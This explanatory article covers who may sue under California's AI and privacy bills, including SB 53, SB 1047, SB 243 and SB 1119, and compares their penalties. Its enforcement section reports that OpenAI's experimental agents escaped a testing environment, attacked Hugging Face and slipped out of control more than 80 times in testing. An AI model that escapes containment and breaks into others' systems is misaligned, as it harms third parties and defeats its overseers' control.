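# Private lawsuits and attorney-general enforcement in California's AI bills

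## How to tell who may enforce a California law

A California bill that puts duties on companies also has to settle who may sue violators. Some bills create a private right of action, which lets a person harmed by a violation sue the violator. Others provide for attorney-general-only enforcement, under which only the state's attorney general may sue. Some bills fall between these two, letting several public bodies sue or letting individuals sue over some violations but not others.

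The state's bills on artificial intelligence from 2023 to 2026 have gone in all of these directions. SB 53, the law on the most powerful AI models, leaves enforcement to the attorney general. (SB stands for Senate Bill, AB for Assembly Bill.) SB 243, on companion chatbots, gives injured users a right to sue, and SB 947, on automated decisions at work, relies on public enforcers. The enforcement clause in such a bill may run to only a few lines, and its effect depends partly on law outside the bill. Four questions bring most of it out:

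1. Who may sue? The answer can be an injured person, a public official, an agency or some mix.
2. For which breach? A right to sue may cover a whole act or a single section of it.
3. What can the winner recover? A clause may offer money for the victim, money for the state, a court order, or only one of these.
4. Which other lawsuits remain possible? Someone with no claim under the bill itself may still have one under older law.

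### Enforcers and remedies

The attorney general is California's chief law officer and sues on behalf of the whole state. District and county attorneys act for counties, and city attorneys act for cities. All of these officials are called "public prosecutors" when they sue on the public's behalf. A bill that names every public prosecutor spreads enforcement across many offices, whereas a bill that names only the attorney general makes enforcement depend on one office's priorities and budget.

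Specialist agencies enforce some statutes. The Labor Commissioner investigates and penalises violations of labour law, and the Civil Rights Department enforces the state's anti-discrimination laws. A complaint can start an investigation, but the person who complains does not control what the agency does next.

A civil penalty is money that a violator pays as punishment in a non-criminal case. It normally goes to the state, so the victim may receive none of it. Damages go to the person who sues. Actual damages match a loss that the plaintiff has proved, while statutory damages are a sum fixed by the statute, which a plaintiff can recover without proving a loss of that size. Restitution returns money or property that the defendant took. Injunctive relief is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Some clauses also make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal fees, which matters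 for small claims that no lawyer would otherwise take. Some require the plaintiff to show a real, particular harm, called injury in fact, in order to sue.

### When a statute does not mention private suits

Many statutes forbid something and provide for a fine but do not mention a suit by the victim. California courts do not readily infer a right to sue from such a statute. The leading case is *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Companies* (1988), about a statute on unfair practices by insurers. The Supreme Court of California had read a private right of action into that statute nine years earlier. It overruled that decision in 1988, partly because the legislative history pointed only to enforcement by the state's Insurance Commissioner. Since then, a private right has existed only where the Legislature has shown that it intended one.

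The method is clearest in the California Supreme Court's *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). Louie Lu dealt cards at a casino that made dealers put 15 to 20 percent of their tips into a pool for other staff. Section 351 of the Labor Code makes a tip the "sole property" of the employee the customer left it for. Lu argued that it would be absurd to give workers this property without letting them sue for it.

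The justices first looked in the text for "clear, understandable, unmistakable terms", such as a sentence allowing any person injured by a violation to sue for damages. Section 351 has no such sentence. Neighbouring sections make a violation a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to 60 days in jail, and make a state department responsible for enforcement. The justices then checked the legislative history and found no sign of a private right to sue. Quoting an earlier decision, they wrote that a plaintiff in that position has a "heavy, perhaps insurmountable, burden". They also declined to apply a test from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, that lets judges add a private remedy if they think it appropriate and needed.

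Under this rule, a plaintiff who wins at trial can lose on appeal. In a later case, Goodman, writing for the appellate court, agreed with a company called SOLO that a customer's $12,000 judgment could not stand because the section at issue gave him no right to sue. Another appellate opinion, reproduced on animallaw.info, mentions a possible exception for "compelling reasons of public policy", but *Lu* leaves little room for it. If neither a bill nor its history mentions private suits, a reader can fairly assume that the bill creates no right to bring them.

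### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) gives private plaintiffs a narrow way to sue over breaches of a statute that has no private right of action. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Zhang v. Super. Ct* (2013) that the UCL "borrows" the rules of other statutes through the word "unlawful" and makes a breach of them a separate ground for suit. Public prosecutors and private plaintiffs can both sue under it. In a 1998 case about cigarette sales to minors, the court let a UCL claim proceed although the criminal statute on such sales gave private plaintiffs no right to sue.

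A judge may order the business to stop the practice and pay restitution, but cannot award damages. Proposition 64, which voters approved in 2004, also limited who may sue. A private plaintiff must now have suffered injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice, and must bring a class action to represent anyone else. A subscriber who paid for a service on false terms may well qualify. Someone distressed by a free chatbot probably does not, and has paid the company no money for a judge to return.

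Drafters can also close the route completely. Under the test that the Supreme Court of California applied in *Zhang*, another provision must actually "bar" the action or clearly permit the conduct, so leaving out a private right is not enough. A sentence forbidding anyone to base a private suit on the bill, under that law or any other, would presumably meet this test, as would a sentence making the disputed conduct lawful.

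A clause under which "only the attorney general" may enforce a bill is difficult because it falls somewhere between two decisions that the Supreme Court of California issued on the same day, and lawyers could argue it either way. In *Zhang*, the court held that a plaintiff may not base a UCL claim on the insurance statute from *Moradi-Shalal*, because the Legislature had contemplated only administrative enforcement. Zhang herself could proceed, since false advertising and bad faith gave her independent grounds. Justice Werdegar agreed with that result but called the broader statement unnecessary. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court allowed a UCL claim based on the federal Truth in Savings Act even though Congress had repealed that act's private right of action. It did so over the objections recorded in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Rose et al. v. Bank of America*.

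### Negligence and product liability

A plaintiff may also sue under older law instead of the new statute. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product. Judges developed such claims mainly through their decisions, and a new statute does not remove them unless the Legislature so provides. The Supreme Court of California denied Lu a claim under section 351 but saw no reason why a worker in his position could not sue for conversion, the wrongful taking of another's property. After *Moradi-Shalal*, policyholders and accident victims likewise remained free to sue insurers for fraud.

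Some bills contain a cumulative-remedies clause, under which the statute's duties and remedies add to those of other laws rather than replace them. The clause makes clear that common-law suits remain available, but they ordinarily do even without it, so the provision to look for is one that bars them.

### The argument over private suits

Supporters of private suits begin with compensation, because a fine does not repay the victim. Lu complained that the state could prosecute his employer for a misdemeanour but, as he read the law, could not recover anybody's tips.

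They also doubt that public offices will enforce these laws, and the most telling evidence comes from their opponents. *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers a bill to limit suits under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), the state's wiretapping statute. The bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, told the committee that the attorney general had power to enforce CIPA but had never done so for online activity. The Alliance meant this as evidence that CIPA should not apply online, but it is at least as good evidence that without private plaintiffs nobody would have enforced the statute there.

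Deterrence is harder to quantify. The Dolores Huerta Foundation and the Consumer Federation of California, which opposed the bill, argued that large companies wanted new rules because the existing rules were holding them accountable.

Opponents of private suits object to the cost of litigation and settlements over technical breaches that hurt nobody. Their argument has judicial support. In *Moradi-Shalal*, the California Supreme Court blamed its own 1979 decision for multiplying lawsuits, coercive settlements and rising insurance costs. The Alliance's best figures come from 64 healthcare-related class actions under CIPA, in which lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million a case and the average class member received $17.67.

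That is damaging evidence about compensation. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because paying 300,000 people $17.67 each still costs a defendant $5.3 million. The sample also comes from an advocate and covers one industry.

### CIPA and SB 690

CIPA dates from 1967. Under section 637.2 of the Penal Code, a person injured by a violation can recover $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they suffered no actual damages.

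The surge in website suits came mostly from section 638.51, which the Legislature added in 2015. It forbids anyone to use a pen register without a court order. A pen register traditionally records the numbers that a telephone dials, but not the conversation. The legal definition also covers any "device or process" that records "addressing" information. Many websites run software that sends visitors' IP addresses (the network addresses of their devices) to advertising or analytics firms, and plaintiffs argued that this software is a pen register. Most federal trial judges in California let such claims go ahead, but most state trial judges dismissed them. In August 2026 a state appellate court tentatively sided with the broader reading, according to Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026). At $5,000 a violation, a site with 1,000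 visitors could in theory owe $5 million.

By the Alliance's count, the suits grew from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 about eighteen months later. Senator Anna Caballero, the bill's author, gave nearly the same numbers in her office's *Senator Caballero’s SB 690 Passed the California Legislature with bipartisan support* (2026), so both counts come from people who wanted the bill to pass. The Alliance also described a lawyer who pursued about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento for one plaintiff, also a lawyer, who had only visited their websites.

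In its analysis, the committee agrees with the complaint and calls the pen-register section "a poster child for abusive lawsuits", but it defends the rest of the act. Section 632, on recording confidential communications, also lets plaintiffs seek $5,000 without proving a loss, yet far fewer recent suits rely on it. Judges presume that internet communications are not confidential, and plaintiffs have to overcome that presumption. Users of Flo, an app that tracks reproductive health, did so when a jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded information that Flo had promised to keep private. Both sections give people the same private right to sue, but a breach of the pen-register section is easier to allege, so which breaches people may sue over deserves as much attention as who may sue.

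Caballero's earlier text of SB 690 exempted any "commercial business purpose" from civil and criminal liability under CIPA's main prohibitions, including wiretapping. By the committee's hearing on 1 July 2026, she had agreed to limit the bill to pen-register claims. It passed the Assembly 66–0 and the Senate 39–0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 (WilmerHale, *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law*, 2026). The final text amends only section 637.2 (*SB 690*, on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, 2026).

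| Question | Before SB 690 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue over a pen register on a website or app? | Any injured person | Only the attorney general, if the defendant is a private actor |
| For which other breaches of CIPA may individuals sue? | All of them | All of them, including wiretapping and secret recording |
| What can the plaintiff recover? | $5,000 per violation or triple actual damages, plus an injunction | The same, but the attorney general is the plaintiff in website and app pen-register cases |
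| Which other lawsuits remain? | Invasion-of-privacy claims and suits under federal wiretap law, among others | The same |

The change also reaches claims still pending in suits that plaintiffs filed within two years before the operative date. Final judgments stand.

The wording protects only "a private actor", although the Alliance's list of victims had included Los Angeles's transit authority. It also reserves actions "under this section" to the attorney general, so a private plaintiff could arguably still enforce the pen-register rule through the UCL. Proposition 64 would stop most such plaintiffs, because people rarely lose money when their IP address goes to an advertiser.

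Reactions split over whether the law went too far or not far enough. *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that the law, promoted as relief from abusive suits, also shields the largest technology companies. Newsom wanted to go further. According to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026), his signing letter asked the Legislature to revisit other parts of CIPA, clearly meaning the wiretapping section.

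### AB 2552: the right to sue as a bargaining chip

SB 690 withdrew a right that plaintiffs were already using. Legislators also trade the right away before a bill becomes law. AB 2552 of 2024 is a clear example because it had nothing to do with technology. Assemblymember Friedman's bill banned two rodenticides and originally let private people sue. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business lobby, opposed it. In its final status report for the year, CalChamber (2024) called the right to sue expansive and an incentive for frivolous lawsuits.

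Amendments of 24 April 2024 removed the private right to sue. CalChamber said that it moved from opposed to neutral because of this one deletion. The governor signed the bill. It still banned the two products, so Friedman's concession was over who could enforce the ban.

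## Frontier-model bills: enforcement by the attorney general

The California Legislature has passed two bills on the most powerful AI models, both by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Neither bill gave injured members of the public a private right of action. The dispute over enforcement was about when the attorney general could act, especially whether a developer could face penalties before its model had hurt anyone.

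### SB 1047: who could sue, and for what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that both houses passed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also required them to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

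The attorney general "may bring a civil action" over any violation of the act. The bill did not say that only the attorney general could sue, but under *Lu* a private right of action requires clear language, and the bill had none for the public. Its only private remedy was for employees, who could ask a judge for a temporary order if a developer silenced or punished them for reporting a danger.

A developer would have owed a civil penalty for a safety breach only if the breach caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This threshold is much lower than critical harm. An injury to one person would have been enough if the developer's breach of a duty had caused it.

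The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for any later one. The bill priced that computing at average market rates for cloud services at the time of training, so a developer's discounts made no difference, and neither did its spending on salaries or data. For a model that used $100 million of computing, the sums are:

- first violation: 10% × $100 million = up to $10 million
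- each later violation: 30% × $100 million = up to $30 million

That is roughly the smallest case for a newly trained model, because the bill did not cover cheaper ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

The attorney general could also ask for injunctive relief, damages, punitive damages (extra money to punish serious misconduct) and legal fees. The harm condition applied to the developer's civil penalty but not to these remedies. The bill directed penalties to a state law-enforcement fund but had no rule for passing damages on to victims, so it is unclear how much an injured person would have gained from the state's suit.

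SB 1047's cumulative-remedies clause kept other lawsuits possible. The bill might also have helped injured people who sued for negligence, because California judges can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm that the law is meant to prevent. The bill voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its customers, and it required judges to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid that liability.

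### The dispute over acting before harm

Earlier versions of SB 1047 also relied on public enforcement. A California State Assembly committee analysis written before the August 2024 amendments describes the attorney general as the enforcer. A digest from the same period, reproduced by LegiPlex, provides for a civil penalty for "a violation of these provisions" and does not mention harm. Under that wording, a developer could have owed a penalty for an inadequate safety protocol even if its model had never injured anyone.

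Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, objected to this in a July 2024 letter to Wiener. It asked him to drop enforcement before harm and focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes that had actually happened. The company argued that safety practice was still changing quickly, so the state would probably prescribe the wrong measures. But SB 1047 was about disasters that no company could pay for, and a developer already facing ruin after a catastrophe has little more to fear from an added penalty.

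Wiener amended the bill in August. Calvin explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, a change meant to answer "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". Calvin credited unnamed industry, academic and open-source groups.

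Anthropic got only part of what it wanted. In practice, the attorney general would have lost the power to fine a developer for careless preparation alone, but could still have sought a penalty for an imminent risk or an injunction before anyone was hurt. Calvin pointed out that California judges grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments also deleted the bill's explicit references to shutting down or deleting a model.

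Critics also feared liability for other people's misuse. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that the bill would punish the original developer when somebody else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use. This worried people who release models openly, because they lose control of them after release. The amendments limited the bill to harm that the developer had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin wrote that the developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Wiener also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", as in negligence law. These were real concessions, but an open developer would still have had to guess how a judge would read "materially enabled".

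In his veto message, Newsom mainly complained that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, with too little regard for how people used them. He did not object to the attorney general's powers, and he mentioned enforcement in general terms, writing that the consequences for bad actors should be severe, clear and enforceable. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the enforcement clause caused the bill to fail.

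### SB 53: smaller penalties, available earlier

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as one whose corporate group also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

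A large frontier developer owes a civil penalty if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send a document that the act requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause does not cover them, so one that concealed a serious incident would break the law but owe no penalty under SB 53.

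Under the act, each company writes its own framework, which must cover a list of topics, and the attorney general can penalise a company that departs from its framework. The act has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, so a company that adopts a weak framework and follows it is largely safe from penalties.

The penalty is recoverable "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", so district attorneys, city attorneys and victims cannot sue for it. This restriction does not mention suits under other laws, and the act has a cumulative-remedies clause. That leaves some room for a plaintiff who has lost money or property to bring a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

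The table applies both acts to a large developer whose model used $100 million of computing.

| What the attorney general could obtain | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a safety breach with no harm or imminent risk | None | Up to $1 million |
| Penalty for a first breach that causes harm | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
| Penalty for each later breach that causes harm | Up to $30 million | Up to $1 million |
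| Injunction | Yes | Not under this act |
| Damages | Yes | Not under this act |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the year's sales. Ten such penalties would equal SB 1047's first penalty, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a misleading statement stays on a website for three months, lawyers could argue that it is one violation or many.

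Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty as soon as a developer ignores its own framework, even if no one has been hurt. Wiener had dropped that power from his earlier bill in August 2024, and a version of it became law a year later with much smaller penalties.

### Whistleblowers may sue

SB 53 does give one group of employees a right to sue. Those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents ("covered employees") may sue a frontier developer for blocking or punishing a protected report. To be protected, the report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

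The rules of proof favour the employee, who has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can issue a temporary order on reasonable cause, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

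Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* describes this as a private right of action. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) adds that relief is limited to injunctions and lawyers' fees. This is consistent with the section, which does not mention damages. But the section's remedies are in addition to those under other laws, including section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute. A dismissed employee who wanted compensation would presumably sue under both sections.

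SB 1047 protected more people, including contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. Under either bill, a whistleblower's claim concerned retaliation or silencing. An employee who proves such a claim can win protection at work but cannot use the claim to make the developer follow its safety framework.

### Criticism over liability, and SB 813

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the law traded away safety and liability provisions. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's general duty of care, damages, penalty that grows with the cost of the model, and ban on contracts that shift liability, which supports the claim about liability. Legislators also removed a safety provision from an earlier version of SB 53 that would have required outside audits starting in 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*,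 2025).

The case for the law is that California did not yet know enough to write stricter rules. Ziosi (2026) explains the approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check their claims. Early rules might entrench the wrong policies, while the evidence could support better ones later. This is a good argument for flexible duties but a weaker one for a low cap on penalties, since a legislature can let a company choose its safety plan and still penalise it heavily for lying about that plan. Checking also requires that someone outside the company have access, which the audits would have provided.

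People injured by a model can still sue for negligence or over a defective product, because SB 53 leaves those claims intact. The 2025 version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have made such suits harder to win, though it would not have barred them. It would have strengthened a developer's defence against claims for personal injury or property damage if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified the developer's model. If a later version of the bill omits that clause, certification would not by itself block a negligence claim.

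### Enforcement since January 2026

News coverage up to early December 2026 does not appear to report any suit for penalties under SB 53. The first public accusation came within weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February.

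OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the company's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model with that rating. The group said OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had complied with SB 53. Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

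The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The episode shows a weakness in a law that requires companies to follow their own promises, because the company writes the promise and can later argue for the narrower reading. A judge might reject that reading, but only if the attorney general sues.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information and added that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Lecher's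 *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or seriously disturbs the community. The attorney general did not present the case as an SB 53 suit, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, both of which resemble acts that SB 53 penalises.

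One reason for the choice may be the remedies. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), while SB 53 offers him only a penalty. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may also have fit the case poorly, because it mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A breach of SB 53 could still enter the case as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

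OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The California Department of Justice alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. If this is true, SB 53's reporting rules did not give the attorney general the information he needed, and he had to rely on subpoenas.

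### What an outsider can do

Under SB 53, anyone may report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. This channel is for incidents, so it does not suit an accusation like the Midas Project's, that a company released a model without following its framework. Someone with evidence of that can send it to the attorney general or publish it, but cannot force the attorney general to act.

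The remaining option is to sue under another law. On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit alleges a breach of California's computer-crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing computer systems without permission. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

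OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The new law removes one defence, but the nonprofit must still prove the breach, including that OpenAI acted "knowingly" when its agents broke in. It may also have to show that it is entitled to sue. The computer-crime statute's own right to sue belongs to the owner or lessee of the affected system or data, and the agents attacked Hugging Face.

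## Companion-chatbot laws: injured users may sue

Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53, but the two laws take nearly opposite approaches to enforcement. SB 243 lets people sue over injuries from companion chatbots and names no public enforcer. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, cited the suicide of a Florida teenager who had become attached to a chatbot.

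### A claim under SB 243, step by step

The law covers operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes simple voice assistants, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help.

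Apps such as Replika, which presents itself as a companion, clearly qualify as companion chatbots. ChatGPT is a harder case. TechNet, a technology trade group, asked whether a chatbot that ran mock job interviews would meet a "social need". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of the July draft, said it normally would not, but that general-purpose chatbots belonged in the bill because some people become intensely attached to them. An exclusion for productivity tools, added later, covers only bots with no other use, so a judge could still treat ChatGPT as a companion chatbot.

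**A breached duty.** The right to sue covers any violation of the act. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled
- keep the chatbot from engaging with users unless it maintains a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, which must include referrals to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors
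- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027

If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the minor to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The plaintiff must have suffered an **injury in fact**, meaning a real harm, "as a result of" the violation. Depression after months of conversation is a harm, but the user would still have to connect it to a violation, such as a missing crisis referral. Unlike the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), SB 243 does not require a loss of money or property, so distress caused by a free chatbot may be enough.

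**Remedies.** A successful plaintiff can obtain an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 also has a cumulative-remedies clause, so the same person can sue for negligence or over a defective product, but can't collect twice for the same loss. The clause helps public prosecutors too. *New Laws 2026* notes that the act provides no civil penalties, but prosecutors can probably seek them under the UCL by treating a breach as an "unlawful" practice. They would not have to show that anybody was injured.

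### What a claim is worth

Suppose a user proves that three breaches caused $200,000 in medical bills and lost earnings. Statutory damages would be $3,000 (3 × $1,000), so the user recovers the $200,000 instead. SB 243's main advantage over a negligence claim is that the operator also pays the user's lawyer.

Now suppose that 10,000 users allege ten breaches each, with no large losses. The total is the number of users who can prove injury, times the violations per user, times $1,000:

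| Users who prove injury | Ten violations each | One violation each |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 200 (2%) | $2 million | $200,000 |

The highest figure is 500 times the lowest, although the operator's conduct is the same in all four cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the right to sue has drawn attention because of the size of the claims it might allow. No court appears to have ruled on how to count violations under SB 243 or on what qualifies as injury in fact.

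The act bars an operator without a suicide protocol from letting its chatbot engage with users, so a plaintiff could count every conversation as a violation. The operator would answer that it had failed once, by not having a protocol. Proof of injury may matter more than the number of violations. Each user would have had different conversations and reacted to them differently, which makes it difficult to try 10,000 claims together.

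### How the right to sue outlasted the audits

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the bill as of March 2025. That version already included the same right to sue, with the same $1,000 minimum. It also required regular third-party audits and made operators take reasonable steps against features that encourage heavier use, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals. Every user would have received a reminder every three hours that the chatbot was not human.

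The July version still had all of this, and required the auditor to be independent and the operator to publish a summary of the audit results. The final act drops the audits and the rule on rewards, and limits the three-hour reminder to users the operator knows are minors. Legislators left the right to sue unchanged but reduced the number of breaches that people could sue over.

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups opposed private suits. They argued that an operator could face liability for a trivial fault, such as a glitch that blocked one of the reminders due every three hours. They preferred a single enforcer like the attorney general, who they said would be more consistent and could give companies guidance. They also said private suits invited abuse and tended to end in confidential settlements.

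The injury requirement addresses much of the complaint about glitches, because users cannot sue over a missed reminder that caused no harm. The point about guidance is stronger, because no agency is responsible for explaining what an adequate suicide protocol contains, and other companies will learn little from confidential settlements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised a related First Amendment objection that the protocol requirement is vague.

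The Assembly committee defended the bill's scope and its audits, which it said would stop companies from "grading their own homework". It did not specifically answer the objection to private suits. Padilla also argued in general terms, saying that companies should be accountable for the products they create. But once the audits were removed, the right to sue was the only enforcement clause left in SB 243.

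The same dispute returned in 2026 with Padilla's SB 300, which proposed to replace the duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit material with a duty to prevent it. A plaintiff would no longer have to show that the operator's precautions were unreasonable. Business groups objected to how the new duty would interact with the right to sue, according to the California State Assembly.

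### AB 1064: a broader ban, vetoed

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went much further than SB 243. It would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual interactions. Amendments on 5 September 2025 narrowed the bill by removing protections for whistleblowers and limits on training AI with children's data, according to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

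*Too Much Chatter* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reported that, under the bill, the attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation and a parent could have sued for damages and other relief.

Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes at length, he called the conduct the bill targeted "abhorrent" but warned that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on these products for minors. He argued that adolescents needed to learn how to use AI safely. He did not object to private suits in the quoted passages, and he signed SB 243 with its private right of action that autumn. He also promised to work on a new bill that built on SB 243.

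### SB 1119: narrower private suits, with public prosecutors

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups criticized the measure, including Children Now, which complained of "serious limitations on the ability to enforce the law", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). The sponsors halted the effort, and Padilla's SB 1119 adopted parts of the measure's framework. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to a California State Senate press release, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

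The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the act the short name "Adam's Law". It lets a child who has suffered actual harm sue the operator, or a parent or guardian sue for the child. Families can sue over five groups of duties:

- a crisis response protocol
- usage reminders and similar safeguards
- default settings that only a parent can change, including a limit of two hours a day
- notices that the chatbot is AI
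- reasonable measures against harmful outputs, such as encouraging self-harm or expressing romantic interest in the child

Families cannot sue under the act over a missing risk assessment, a skipped audit or the sale of a child's personal information. Only public prosecutors can take action over those breaches, and they can enforce the rest of the act too.

| Question | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
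| Who may sue? | Anyone with injury in fact | A child with actual harm, or a parent or guardian for the child; public prosecutors |
| For which breach? | Any | Families: the five groups above. Prosecutors: any |
| What can the winner recover? | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; injunction; legal fees | Families: actual damages, injunction, legal fees. Prosecutors: up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional, plus legal fees |
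| Which other lawsuits remain? | Suits under other laws | The same, except private UCL claims over a breach of SB 1119 |

The attorney general is the only public prosecutor who can seek an injunction under SB 1119. One negligent violation of the bill that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million, whereas SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million.

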